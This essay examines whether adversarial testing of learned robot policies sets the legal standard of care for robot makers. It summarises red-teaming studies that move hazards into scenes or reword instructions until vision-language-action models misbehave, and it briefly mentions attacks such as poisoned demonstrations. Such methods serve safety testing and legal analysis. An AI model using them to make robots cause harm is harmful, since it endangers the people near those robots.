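# Does adversarial testing before release define reasonable care for robot makers?

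## Learned robots, how they fail and the legal routes to compensation

A learned policy is a trained neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings and instructions into movements. Robots that run on learned policies can do household jobs too complex for engineers to program move by move, but they can also fail in ways their makers did not program. People injured by these robots will usually seek compensation from the maker. A court then has to decide whether the maker was careless or sold a defective product.

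These robots are already reaching homes. Ian Stewart, an American product liability lawyer writing for CLM, an association of insurance-claims and litigation professionals, cites 1X Technologies' NEO ($20,000, or $499 a month), Unitree's R1 ($4,900) and Figure AI's third humanoid, which the company placed in homes for alpha testing in late 2025. He adds that no coherent American regulatory framework governs these robots. Judges and juries are therefore left to decide many questions after the fact.

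Researchers have developed adversarial testing, also called red teaming, which deliberately searches for conditions under which a system behaves dangerously instead of trying it under typical conditions. A maker can do this before it sells any robots. Negligence law requires a maker to protect the people its robots might hurt by taking the precautions a reasonable maker would have taken in the circumstances. Lawyers call this the standard of care, and adversarial testing might affect it in different ways.

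Adversarial testing before release might be necessary for reasonable care, so that a maker who skips it is careless. It might be sufficient, so that a maker who does it is not liable. Or it might be only evidence, which a court weighs along with the size of the danger, the cost of preventing it and what the maker did with the results. Neither of the first two claims implies the other. For example, a haulage firm is careless if it never inspects its brakes, but it is also careless if it finds them worn and sends the lorry out anyway.

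### From camera image to arm movement

A conventional welding arm in a car factory repeats a path that an engineer programmed point by point. The engineer also set the speeds and the conditions for stopping, and a fence usually keeps people out of reach. If the arm hits something, an investigator can look for a wrong coordinate, a missing stop condition or a worn joint.

That method doesn't suit kitchens, because cups and kettles don't stay in the same place. The current answer is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a learned policy that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, a review of the field by Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), restricts the term to systems that generate the control commands directly, which excludes those in which a model picks from a set of ready-made skills. This technical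 distinction has some legal interest, because a maker whose robot chooses among forty fixed motions can inspect all forty before the sale, whereas a VLA has no such list.

*CogACT2* (2026) describes a recent design of this kind. The robot's software passes the current camera images and the instruction to a vision-language model, a network already trained on pictures and text. That model converts both into tokens, which are lists of numbers. A second network, the action transformer, takes in those tokens along with others that represent the robot's own state and a short run of future actions, one token per action. Every token can affect every other at every layer of the network. The action tokens begin as random noise, and the network refines them over several passes until they form a usable sequence of movements. The robot carries out some or all of that sequence, takes new images and begins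 again. In π0, another VLA that Kawaharazuka and colleagues review, the action module outputs whole blocks of movements at once, at rates of up to 50 per second.

Pixels that show a kettle enter that chain along with all the other pixels, and they may or may not change the numbers that come out. No step in the chain looks up "kettle" and applies a rule about kettles. Unless the maker fixes the random starting point, the same kitchen and the same request can produce slightly different movements on different runs, so an investigator who restages an accident may not reproduce it.

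Training determines the network's output. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes each training example as a combination of camera views, the instruction given to the robot and the sequence of actions it performed. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numerical settings that govern its calculations, until its outputs resemble the demonstrated actions. Google's RT-1, which Kawaharazuka and colleagues treat as the first VLA to unify a broad range of tasks, learned from 130,000 episodes covering 700 tasks. Good demonstrations often require a person to steer the robot by remote control, which is expensive, and the same review warns that many datasets cover only a narrow range of tasks. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen must therefore extrapolate from its training data much of the time.

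### Failures without a faulty line of code

Suppose the owner of a home robot arm asks it to fetch a cup. A kettle that has just boiled stands between the arm and the cup. The arm reaches straight for the cup and knocks the kettle off the counter, and the water scalds someone standing nearby.

Suppose that the people who recorded the training demonstrations had tidied the counter first. The network learned to reach for cups, but nothing in its training distinguished a clear path from one with a kettle in it. The resulting accident is a learned failure, meaning harmful behaviour that comes from what the policy learned, with no broken part and no identifiable faulty line of code. The code that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds, and it worked correctly on the day of the accident. The problem lies in the network's weights. There may be billions of them, and no single weight accounts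 for the kettle, so an engineer cannot open the file and correct the mistake. The maker can collect new demonstrations and retrain the network, or it can add a safeguard around the network that catches the bad movement.

Someone may still be responsible for a robot's failure when no line of code is at fault, because people chose the demonstrations, decided when the robot was ready and decided what safeguards to fit. Ordinary engineering often helps, too. After its delivery robots crashed into glass bus shelters in Chicago, Serve Robotics added a simple rule to the software that makes the robots slow down near shelters, according to *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*, an article on the site of GRASP Lab, the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory. The crashes were an example of an "edge case", a situation that developers and their simulators have not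 modelled.

Real accidents are also harder to classify than the kettle. On 26 October 2026 a robot operated by Starship Technologies, a delivery company, entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A bus driver braked hard, and up to nine passengers were injured. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, the company attributed the misread signal to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. That sounds like a failure of learned perception. But *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026), in which the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 relays the newspaper El Cronista, reports that the company also admitted that a light sensor had not worked properly, which would be a hardware fault. Both explanations could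 be true. Sometimes a person is controlling the robot's movement. Stewart notes that NEO ships at roughly 60 to 70% autonomy, with a remote operator in a headset supplying the rest.

These accidents can all happen without anyone intending harm. Someone could also make a robot misbehave on purpose, by sticking a specially computed pattern on the kettle, tampering with the camera feed or slipping corrupted demonstrations into the training data. Unlike in the kettle accident, the maker will then argue that the attacker caused the injury, and the injured person will have to reply that a reasonable maker would have foreseen the attack and guarded against it.

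The word "adversarial" can confuse this point, since the adversary in adversarial testing is normally the maker's own test team or a program that the team runs. Whether a result concerns accidents or attacks depends on the condition that the search finds. The team learns something about ordinary accidents if it finds that a steel kettle to the left of the cup is enough to cause the sweep. If it instead finds a pattern of pixels that no kitchen contains, it learns something about attacks, which is little help to a person scalded by an ordinary kettle.

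### The kettle example in figures

This comparison of precautions with harms uses invented numbers, not a real accident rate. The maker sells 50,000 arms, and each stays in use for three years, which makes 150,000 robot-years. The sweep injures one person per 20,000 robot-years, so the expected number of injuries across the fleet is 7.5. Each injury costs $400,000, counting medical bills, lost wages and pain, so the expected harm is $3.0 million.

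Adversarial testing before release would cost the maker $500,000, or $10 per robot. A monitoring guard, which is separate software that checks the arm's movements and stops it when it is about to hit an obstacle, would cost $300,000, or $6 per robot. The guard would prevent 60% of the injuries, or 4.5 injuries and $1.8 million of harm, leaving 3 injuries and $1.2 million of harm.

The $500,000 spent on a test prevents scalds only if the maker acts on the results, for instance by fitting the guard. A maker who had thought about hot liquids in kitchens could also fit the guard without running the test. Both points count against treating testing as the whole of reasonable care.

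Even a respectable programme of trials can easily miss a danger this rare, which would then hurt seven or eight people. If injuries occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in *N* robot-years is 1 − e^(−*N*/20,000). If the maker placed 200 arms in volunteers' homes for six months, the resulting 100 robot-years would give it a chance of about 0.5% of seeing even one scalding. For a 95% chance, it would need about 60,000 robot-years, which is two fifths of the fleet's total use over three years. The chance of discovering the danger is somewhat better than these figures suggest, because volunteers might also report a kettle that tipped over in an empty kitchen.

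### Judging the maker and judging the product

The scalded person has two main routes to compensation. One is a negligence claim, in which the court judges the maker's conduct, including what it tested, when, and what it did next. The claimant has to show that the maker owed them a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable maker would have done, and that this caused the injury.

In a product liability claim, the court judges the product. Under strict liability, the claimant must show a defect and an injury it caused, so a maker who took every care can still lose. Testing matters less directly here, because a robot arm can be safe without testing or dangerous despite thorough testing. The claim can still resemble negligence, since many American courts decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a safer feasible design was worth its cost, and a careful maker would have asked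 much the same question.

American courts recognise three kinds of product defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the maker's own design, such as one robot arm out of thousands with a cracked gripper. It has a design defect if the design creates a danger in every unit that a safer feasible design would have reduced. It has a warning defect if the maker fails to give users the information they need to avoid a risk.

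Stewart thinks that all three apply to home robots and that none fits cleanly. Design is the most difficult. Stewart asks what "design" the claimant is attacking if the robot keeps learning in the customer's home. This problem arises only when learning continues after the sale. A maker can also freeze the weights before shipping and change them only through its own updates, as the kettle arm's maker does. All 50,000 units carry the same weights, the maker knows which version it shipped, and every unit has the tendency to sweep. These facts point towards a design claim. A warning claim is also possible ("keep hot liquids out of the arm's reach"), and Stewart considers failure to warn perhaps the most immediately usable theory for home robots generally. A manufacturing claim looks the least promising, since no arm came out different from the others.

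Claimants in the European Union also have to show that the product was defective, but the maker can escape liability by proving that existing scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect.

### Three meanings of "state of the art"

In both Europe and the United States, makers defending themselves tend to say that they met the state of the art. The phrase has at least three meanings, and an argument that switches between them can make a weak defence look strong.

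"State of the art" can mean industry custom, which is what other makers of similar robots do. It can also mean the best feasible technology, which is what a maker could have done with the tools available at a bearable cost, even if no competitor did it. Or it can mean the limit of what could be known, in which case the issue is whether anyone could have discovered the danger using the science of the day.

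Suppose that none of the kettle arm maker's rivals runs adversarial tests, but a university group has published a search program that works on arms like this one and finds the sweep within a week. The maker has followed custom but has fallen short of the best feasible technology, assuming the program is affordable. It also cannot claim that the danger lay beyond existing knowledge, because a week's search would have exposed it. Now suppose instead that every maker, including this one, runs adversarial tests, and that no known method could have found the sweep. The maker has then followed custom and can claim that the danger lay beyond existing knowledge, but it may still have fallen short of the best feasible technology, because a guard that stops the arm before it strikes anything might have been feasible.

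### Robot injury suits now in court

Trudy Perez, a parking attendant at Arizona State University, is suing Starship Technologies in Maricopa County Superior Court for strict product liability and negligence. She alleges that a delivery robot reversed into her without warning in September 2023, when she was 73, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), which draws on the court records. She claims that the robot's self-driving software and sensors were defective, and that an unnamed remote operator either failed to step in or steered the robot into her. Starship disputes liability. The reported allegations do not specifically include a learned failure, but "defective software" is broad enough for Perez's lawyers to argue one later. The suit was still under way on 6 November 2026, according to *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026). In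 Austin, a cyclist has sued the robot company Avride over a collision at an intersection, the radio station US 105 reported. Cases involving cars reached the courts sooner, and Tesla settled one over a fatal 2023 pedestrian crash in Arizona that involved its Full Self-Driving software, as *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* (Chen, 2026) reported in June.

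## What adversarial testing of robots finds and what it misses

The maker of the kettle arm would not have had to invent a way of looking for the sweep, because *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) describes a suitable method. The program adds one hazardous object to an ordinary simulated scene and keeps moving it until the robot does something dangerous with it. The robot's instruction stays the same, and the search does not need access to the policy's internals.

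### How RedVLA searches

The team first lets a policy do its ordinary task, such as moving a bowl to a plate, and records where the gripper goes and when it closes. Simple rules then pick out the corridors where the gripper travels more than 5 centimetres within a second, the points where it closes on something, and the spots where it bobs up and down. An object anywhere else often affects the policy no more than background clutter does.

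A human tester next chooses a harm that the simulator can check for automatically, such as the gripper hitting a wine bottle, the gripper holding a knife, or a book lying on a lit stove. The tester takes the matching object from a library, puts it in one of the marked places and tries the scene on a stand-in policy, adjusting the object's position by hand until the stand-in misbehaves. A reviewer confirms that the task can still be done safely.

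The automatic search begins only then, when the program runs the policy under test. If the harm does not occur, the program finds the point where the gripper came nearest to the object and moves the object one centimetre towards it. If the target is a wrongful grasp, it instead uses the nearest point at which the gripper closed. If the move would push the object into something solid, the program halves the distance. It then runs the policy again, stopping after the first harmful run or after ten rounds. On the kettle arm's counter, this would mean sliding the kettle towards the arm's path a centimetre at a time.

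Zhang and colleagues write the aim as an optimisation problem:

maximise E[J_C(τ)] over s₀′, subject to E[J_R(τ)] ≥ δ

Here s₀′ is the altered starting scene and τ is one complete run of the robot in it. J_C(τ) is the safety cost, which measures how much of the chosen harm occurred during the run. J_R(τ) is the robot's score on its task, and δ is the lowest score that counts as doing the task. E is the average over many runs, since the same scene can turn out differently each time. The program looks for the starting scene in which the robot does the most harm, among scenes where the task is still feasible.

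The feasibility condition keeps the test fair by requiring that the robot have a safe route. A robot arm surrounded by bottles will hit one, and a maker could reasonably dismiss that result. The program applies the formula only roughly. It stops at the first harmful run instead of searching for the worst scene, and it assumes that moving a single object leaves a safe route open, without measuring this during the search.

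### What an attack success rate of 95.5% means

The team tried RedVLA on six VLAs in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. It built 135 scenes and sorted them into ten suites by the type of damage and how it happens. Some harms happen in a single moment (the arm knocks over a bottle), some build up through repetition (the arm repeatedly strikes a bowl), and others result from a sequence of actions (the robot turns on the stove, then puts a book on it). The team ran ten trials of each scene.

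The main result is the attack success rate, which measures the share of test episodes in which the search triggered the targeted unsafe behaviour, not the rate of accidents.

| Model | Attack success rate | Robot finished the task and also did the harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.9% | 36.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.5% | 46.8% |
| VLA-Adapter | 89.9% | 49.9% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 91.6% | 48.1% |
| π0 | 93.2% | 57.6% |
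| π0.5 | 95.5% | 63.6% |

The right-hand column shows that π0.5 did its job and also did the harm in nearly two thirds of its runs. An ordinary trial that recorded only whether the bowl reached the plate would have marked all of those runs as passes.

More trials in ordinary scenes would not have helped much. In one comparison, the unsafe behaviour occurred in 0.5% of episodes in the original scenes and in 93.2% after the team added a hazardous object. Part of that gap is expected, because a robot can't pick up a knife if the scene doesn't contain one. But a maker whose trials never include a knife won't find out what its robot does with one.

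The table is not a safety ranking. OpenVLA has the lowest attack success rate, but it is also the least capable of the six models. It completed 76.5% of the ordinary tasks, against 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version. Its low average comes mostly from the suites that need a sequence of actions, where its attack success rate was between 23.3% and 28.0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its general weakness, which seems right, because a robot that rarely manages to turn on the stove will also rarely complete an attack that uses the stove to burn a book. The averages also give every suite equal weight, although one suite contains 35 scenes and four contain only three each.

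The 95.5% figure is the success rate for searches, each of which allows several tries. When the team reran π0.5 in the scenes it had found for that model, a single run triggered the harm 59.3% of the time, and at least one of five runs did so 87.7% of the time. Even before the automatic search, the scenes that testers had arranged by hand triggered the harm in 38.7% to 57.0% of single runs, depending on the model. A good deal of RedVLA's success therefore came from a person thinking about where a knife might cause trouble, and from trying more than once. This weakens a maker's argument that only sophisticated software could have exposed the danger.

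Building and checking the 135 scenes also took little human effort, at three to five minutes each, or about seven to eleven hours in total. The code's licence permits only non-commercial use, so a robot maker would have to get permission or write its own version. The maker would also need a simulation of its own robot, whereas the researchers could use a ready-made one.

RedVLA's four categories of physical hazard are damage to objects, misuse of dangerous items, damage to the robot, and harm to the environment, such as fire. They do not include bodily injury, and the library of hazardous objects contains knives, forks, bottles, books and mugs, but no people. If the robot had knocked over a kettle during the search, the simulator would have recorded damage to an object, and the score would have been the same whether or not the water reached anyone. An injured person's expert would have to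 explain how the recorded hazard could lead to an injury, which is easy for a toppled kettle and a scald but harder for a robot that presses too hard on a cabinet.

### The guard and the physical robots

Zhang and colleagues then used the failures to build a safeguard, SimpleVLA-Guard. This small network takes in π0's internal numbers at every step, estimates how likely the run is to turn dangerous, and halts the robot when the estimate crosses a threshold. The team developed and tested it on 800 runs, half safe and half unsafe. Half of the safe runs included a hazardous object that the robot did not disturb, because otherwise the guard might have learned to stop whenever a knife was in view.

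The team advertises a cut in attack success of "up to 59.5%", which is measured in percentage points. On tasks that appeared in the guard's training, attack success fell from 90.9% to 31.4%, so the guard prevented about 65% of the staged harms. On two tasks the team held back from training, attack success fell from 98.3% to 46.7%, a relative cut of about 52%.

The guard also interrupted harmless work. Success on ordinary tasks fell by about 4 percentage points for the familiar ones and by 10 points for the new ones. A maker deciding whether to fit such a guard would have to count the 10-point drop against it, because people buy home robots to get jobs done.

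These results don't support the figure of 60% for injuries prevented by the guard in the kettle example, which was hypothetical. The team staged the test scenes to go wrong, using hazards from the same library that had supplied the training data. It is not known how the guard would handle a hazard outside that library.

The team also tested the idea on two physical Franka arms, a common research model, running π0 and π0.5. The arms had to put a cup, a carrot or a pear on a bowl, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers then laid a knife on the target object and stood cups in the arm's path. The robots grasped the knife in the cup and pear tasks, and knocked over the obstacle cups in the carrot and pear tasks. The unsafe behaviour occurred more than 80% of the time, with ten trials per task.

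Physical arms also reach straight through obstacles and pick up the knife instead of the pear, so the behaviour is not an artefact of the simulator. But with only ten trials, nine harmful runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The experiment also gives little idea of how reliably a particular simulated failure predicts a physical one, because the researchers chose placements that were likely to cause trouble.

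### Rewording the instruction

A robot can also go wrong because its owner phrased a request in an unexpected way. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, a picture of the scene and a brief description of the task. They asked it for challenging instructions that a user might give. They could then run the robot on each instruction, show GPT-4o the ones that made the robot fail, and ask for more like them.

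The first batch of alternative instructions was enough to lower OpenVLA's success rate. In simulation, the robot picked up a Coke can in 76.0% of trials with the benchmark's own instruction and in 30.8% with one of 100 alternatives. For 3D-Diffuser, a much smaller model, success fell from 90% to 53% on one set of tasks and from 79% to 3% on another. The failures are hard to predict. OpenVLA succeeded with "Grip the can gently and lift it off the surface" but failed with "Use your gripper to gently grasp the can".

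Tong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, trained a program to write such instructions by rewarding it when the robot failed. Programs trained this way tend to repeat one trick, so the team designed theirs to produce widely varied wordings. In simulation, the average success rate of π0 and OpenVLA fell from 93.33% to 5.85%.

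These drops are enormous, but they mostly measure the wrong thing for liability, because a robot that fails to pick up a can usually hasn't hurt anyone. Karnik and colleagues looked at danger separately and defined it narrowly, as objects falling off the table. They give examples but don't report how often this happened. In one example, the robot was asked to rotate a blue object by ten degrees while keeping it in place, and it still made something fall off the table. That example deserves more attention from lawyers than the large drops, because a filter that blocks dangerous requests would have let this one through.

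### Letting past failures choose the next test

Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, used the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. Their program places one of seven objects, such as a can, a carrot or a sponge, somewhere on a simulated table, and the robot has to pick it up. After each test the program retrains a simple statistical model that predicts which placements will fail. One version then gives every candidate placement a score:

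score = α × p + (1 − α) × d

Here p is the predicted probability of failure, and d measures how different the placement is from those already tried. The weight α starts near zero and rises to 0.85 as testing goes on, so the program tries a wide range of placements at first and later concentrates on placements where failure is predicted to be likely.

The team ran 200 tests at a time and repeated each experiment ten times. Nvidia's GR00T-N1.6 model failed 35.6% of the tests when objects were placed at random and 65.3% with the best guided search. The failure rate rose from 54.0% to 73.7% for π0 and from 36.7% to 60.0% for EO-1. Spreading the tests out without learning from the failures found almost no more failures than random placement.

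A failure rate therefore depends on the test as much as on the robot, and each side in a lawsuit could cite the rate that helped its case. OpenVLA failed in about 95% of the random placements in this study, yet it succeeded 76% of the time when Karnik and colleagues used the benchmark's own wording. Both tests used the SimplerEnv simulator and asked the robot to pick something up, but the objects and their positions differed, which was apparently enough to produce the gap.

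"Failure" here again means that the robot did not grasp and lift the object, which is not in itself a harm. But failures cluster, and an inexpensive program can learn where, and both findings are relevant to liability. A maker that ran only 200 random trials would have used its testing budget poorly, judged by what researchers had published by June 2026.

### Predicting failures without running the robot

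*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict a robot's failure rate without testing it in a simulator or in the real world. Setting up an accurate simulator for a camera-driven policy can take months. The paper's program, RoboART, instead uses an image generator to edit images from the robot's own cameras, adding a rubbish bin or a person, tinting the light, or recolouring the table. It then measures how far each edited image lies from the training images in the policy's internal representation. The share of edited images that lie too far away is the predicted failure rate, so if 30% do, RoboART predicts that the robot will succeed 70% of the time.

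The team, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, checked these predictions in more than 500 trials on a physical arm, covering two policies and twelve changed conditions. Predicted and actual success rates differed by 10 percentage points on average for one policy and by 19 for the other. The 19-point error is large, but some of it is noise because the team ran only about 20 physical trials per condition.

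Intuition is a poor substitute for testing, as one result shows. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made hardly any difference. Without testing, one would naturally expect the person to disturb the robot more.

The researchers then recorded about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions that RoboART had predicted to be worst, and retrained the policy. Its success rate in those conditions rose between twofold and sevenfold. It also improved under other lighting and backgrounds for which they had collected no new demonstrations. This matters for a maker's liability because it suggests that some learned failures take little work to fix once someone has found them. The experiment concerned failed grasps, though, and a fix that improves grasping may not stop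 an arm from hitting things on the way.

RoboART can detect only changes that show up in a picture. A full kettle and an empty one can look identical, so the method would miss any failure that depends on the difference in weight.

### What robot companies have done

The best evidence that a robot developer has used adversarial testing on its own policies also comes from Google DeepMind. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), its Gemini Robotics Team ran policies inside AI-generated video. Given a starting image and the movements the policy orders, the video model predicts what the robot's four cameras would show next. The policy responds to those images, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. A tester can put a human hand in the simulated workspace without endangering anyone.

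The team used another AI model to filter the proposed scenes. It kept those that contained a hazard and an ambiguity, and whose danger was not clear from the picture or the request alone. In one scene the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", and the robot's gripper touched a person's hand on its way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The team rebuilt these scenes with physical props, and the real robot behaved the same way. Touching the person's hand is closer to bodily injury than anything in RedVLA.

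Most of the study's more than 1,600 physical trials compared how well eight versions of the policy did their ordinary tasks, in familiar and altered scenes. They showed that the simulator could rank the versions correctly, but they do little to confirm the safety findings. They do not give a rate of dangerous behaviour or show how many of the simulator's alarms are false. The team also reports that objects sometimes appear from nowhere in the generated video, and that the simulator handles contact with small objects poorly.

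By December 2025, then, at least one large developer had tried these tools on its own robots. The team presents the red teaming as a demonstration of what the simulator can do, which is weaker evidence than a rule requiring it before any policy ships. Other companies have staff or money in this research. An Amazon group contributed to Embodied Red Teaming, which Hyundai helped fund. A Sony AI researcher co-wrote *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a related method for generating varied instructions. An employee's name on a paper makes it hard for the employer to claim it didn't know about the method, but doesn't establish that the employer's products were tested with it.

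### From a simulated failure to a real accident

Most of these results come from simulation, and makers will object to that, but the objection is weaker than it used to be. *SimFoundry* (2026), hosted on Nvidia's research site, describes a system that builds simulated copies of real scenes from a video. Across seven tasks and five policy designs, success rates in the simulated and real scenes had an average correlation of 0.911, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But a high correlation doesn't show that the simulated success rates are accurate. If a simulator understated every robot's success rate by 20 percentage points, the correlation would still be 1. A simulator can also correctly predict which robot is better at stacking cups but wrongly predict how boiling water spills.

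*MANIGUARD* (2026) is more relevant to a court because it compares matched simulated and physical scenes and classifies each run as safe or unsafe, whether or not the robot finished its task. But each physical figure comes from 30 runs, and each type of task has only one fixed physical scene.

A harder problem is that a search can find only the harms someone chose to look for. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RedVLA depends on a list of objects and violations drawn up in advance. If nobody lists a hot kettle, the search will not report hazards involving one. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for extending such a list, developed at the University of Michigan and NASA. People and chatbots go through a robot's planning model, ask what each action assumes and what happens if the assumption is false, and then add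 whatever the model left out. In a test on planning problems for a Mars mission, the gains levelled off after about six rounds. The method works on plans written in symbols, so it might help a maker notice that kitchens contain boiling water, but it could not reveal that a trained network sweeps kettles off counters. A careful maker would therefore want both kinds of test.

The list can also be too narrow because it covers only the policy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that testers of generative AI concentrate on flaws in individual models and neglect how models, users and surroundings interact. This criticism applies at least as well to robots. When a home robot hands control to a remote operator, someone could get hurt because each side assumed the other was watching the kettle, and sliding objects around a simulated table would not expose that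 risk. A search for ordinary accidents also may not cover deliberate attacks, which researchers have shown can make these policies misbehave.

An attack success rate doesn't measure how often the hazard occurs in use. Suppose a search puts a hot kettle in the arm's way, and the arm sweeps it off the counter 90% of the time. To estimate the injury rate, the maker also has to know how often a hot kettle is in the way in real kitchens, and how often someone is close enough to be scalded. The kettle example assumed one injury per 20,000 robot-years, or one per 2 million fetches if each arm fetches 100 cups a year. A 90% sweep rate fits that figure if a hot kettle is in the way on one fetch in 90,000 and one sweep in 20 scalds somebody. If a hot kettle were in the way on one fetch in 900, the attack success rate would still be 90%, but the same fleet would injure about 750 people instead of seven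 or eight.

Makers can fairly use this argument against a claimant who cites a figure like 95.5% to a jury, but it does not excuse them from finding out more. A maker that knows about the sweep can survey kitchens or review footage from its home trials to learn how often kettles get in the way. If it never tries to find out, it is partly responsible for not knowing.

A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. RedVLA moves an object at most ten centimetres in total, so a kettle that starts 15 centimetres from the arm's path might never get close enough. Random trials under realistic conditions let a maker calculate an upper limit on the failure rate in those conditions. A search that finds nothing doesn't, because it picks scenes that look likely to cause trouble. The maker can claim only that one search, with a particular list and budget, found nothing. That result is stronger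 evidence if the same search finds dangers the testers already know about, which a maker could check by planting a few.

Clean results also go out of date. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026), a study of simulated driving, found that its search mainly picked up the failures of the one driving policy it had trained against, and did not transfer to others. RedVLA's scenes transferred better. After the team refined them on one model, their success in single runs rose by about ten percentage points on average across the models it tested. Still, models share only some of their failures. If a maker retrains its network and sends the update to robots in 50,000 kitchens, last year's clean search is weak evidence about the new policy.

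The newest work makes the search part of training. In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (November 2026), a program called Alice looks for a weakness in the current policy and the records of its runs, then proposes the changes to the scene most likely to break the policy, including changes halfway through a run. A second program, Bob, revises the policy to cope with them. This is probably a good way to make robots more robust, but a policy revised to handle Alice's scenes ought to do well in them, so they no longer serve as a test. To learn how the finished robot copes with anything else, the maker has to run a new search with scenes not used in training.

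## Reasonable care and the duty to test

Courts ask what a sensible robot maker would have done given what the defendant knew, or should have known, at the time. They do not expect it to prevent every accident, because some precautions cost far more than the harm they would avert. Much of the American law on this comes from lawsuits about barges. Judge Learned Hand wrote the two best-known opinions for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, and both concern people who failed to discover a danger.

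### The Hand formula

On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C* was tied up at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug adjusted her mooring lines badly. She drifted off with five other barges and hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her hull. Two tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking, and she sank. The bargee, whose job was to look after her, had gone ashore the previous afternoon.

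The court had to decide whether it was careless of the barge's owner to leave her unattended. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break loose (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if

B < P × L

For the kettle arm's guard, B is $300,000. The fair comparison is with the $1.8 million of harm that the guard would avert, not with the whole expected harm. The averted harm is six times B, so a maker that knew about the sweep and left the guard off would struggle to defend itself.

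Hand put no numbers into his formula. He used it to explain why there could be no general rule about absent bargees, since the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, and a bargee has to go ashore sometimes. The court held only that this owner should have had somebody aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse. The bargee had been away for 21 hours and made up a story about it. The owner therefore recovered all of its loss from the collision but only two thirds of its loss from the sinking.

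Because the bargee was absent, nobody found the hole in time, though his absence didn't cause it. This makes the case a closer match for an untested robot than the formula alone suggests. Hand also reasoned that a bargee on board would have gone below, seen the damage and called for help from tugs that had the pumps to save the barge. Someone who says that a robot maker should have tested has to argue likewise that the test would have found the danger and that the maker could have done something about it.

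### The tugs that missed the forecast

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were each towing three coal barges up the Atlantic coast. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale blew up the next day, and each tug lost the last barge in its tow.

The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast two forecasts a day. The morning forecast for 8 March included increasing winds, and four other tows took shelter at the breakwater that day, partly because of it. The evening forecast was for worse weather. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* received neither forecast, because the only radios aboard belonged to the masters and were broken. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had received a report like the evening one.

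In the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugs liable for not having radios, even though only one line supplied them. He wrote that what most firms do is usually reasonable, but courts must make the final decision about what care requires, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

In the case, Hand said the industry had no custom on radios to override, since some tugs had them and some did not. He reasoned that when some operators have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others too slack. His more famous remark about lagging trades went further than he needed to decide the case. People nonetheless often cite the case as one in which a court overrode the custom of a whole industry. For example, *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), an article on legal fault and AI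 systems, says that the availability of radios created a duty "regardless of industry custom".

A person injured by a robot would therefore have a stronger case if they could identify a company that already does adversarial testing before release. Google DeepMind is the obvious candidate, although its research demonstration is very different from a shipping line fitting radios to tugs in commercial use.

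The comparison with radios also has a weakness that favours makers. The forecast already existed, a cheap and reasonably reliable radio would have delivered it, and other masters had shown what a prudent person would do on hearing it. Adversarial testing has to produce the warning itself, and it might not. The owner of a tug also knew that storms happen, whereas the maker of the kettle arm may not know that its network tends to sweep at all.

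The barges were also unfit for a March gale, and their pumps failed. That halved what the tugs' owner had to pay for each barge, but it didn't excuse the missing radios. Similarly, a robot maker who blames the person who left a hot kettle beside a robot arm may owe less but still be liable, depending on the state's rules for shared fault.

### What a maker should have known

Courts use constructive knowledge to treat a maker as knowing what reasonable inquiry would have revealed. Otherwise, the easiest way for a maker to avoid liability would be never to look for defects.

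The leading American example is an asbestos case. Borel installed industrial insulation for 33 years and developed asbestosis and mesothelioma. The makers of the insulation had not tested its effects on installers and had ignored research that had been public for over 30 years, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973), a digest of the decision. The makers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers before about 1968, and they objected that the trial judge had told the jury they had a duty to test. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the case, rejected both arguments. It called the duty to test well established and said that courts must judge what a maker could foresee by treating it as an expert that tests its products.

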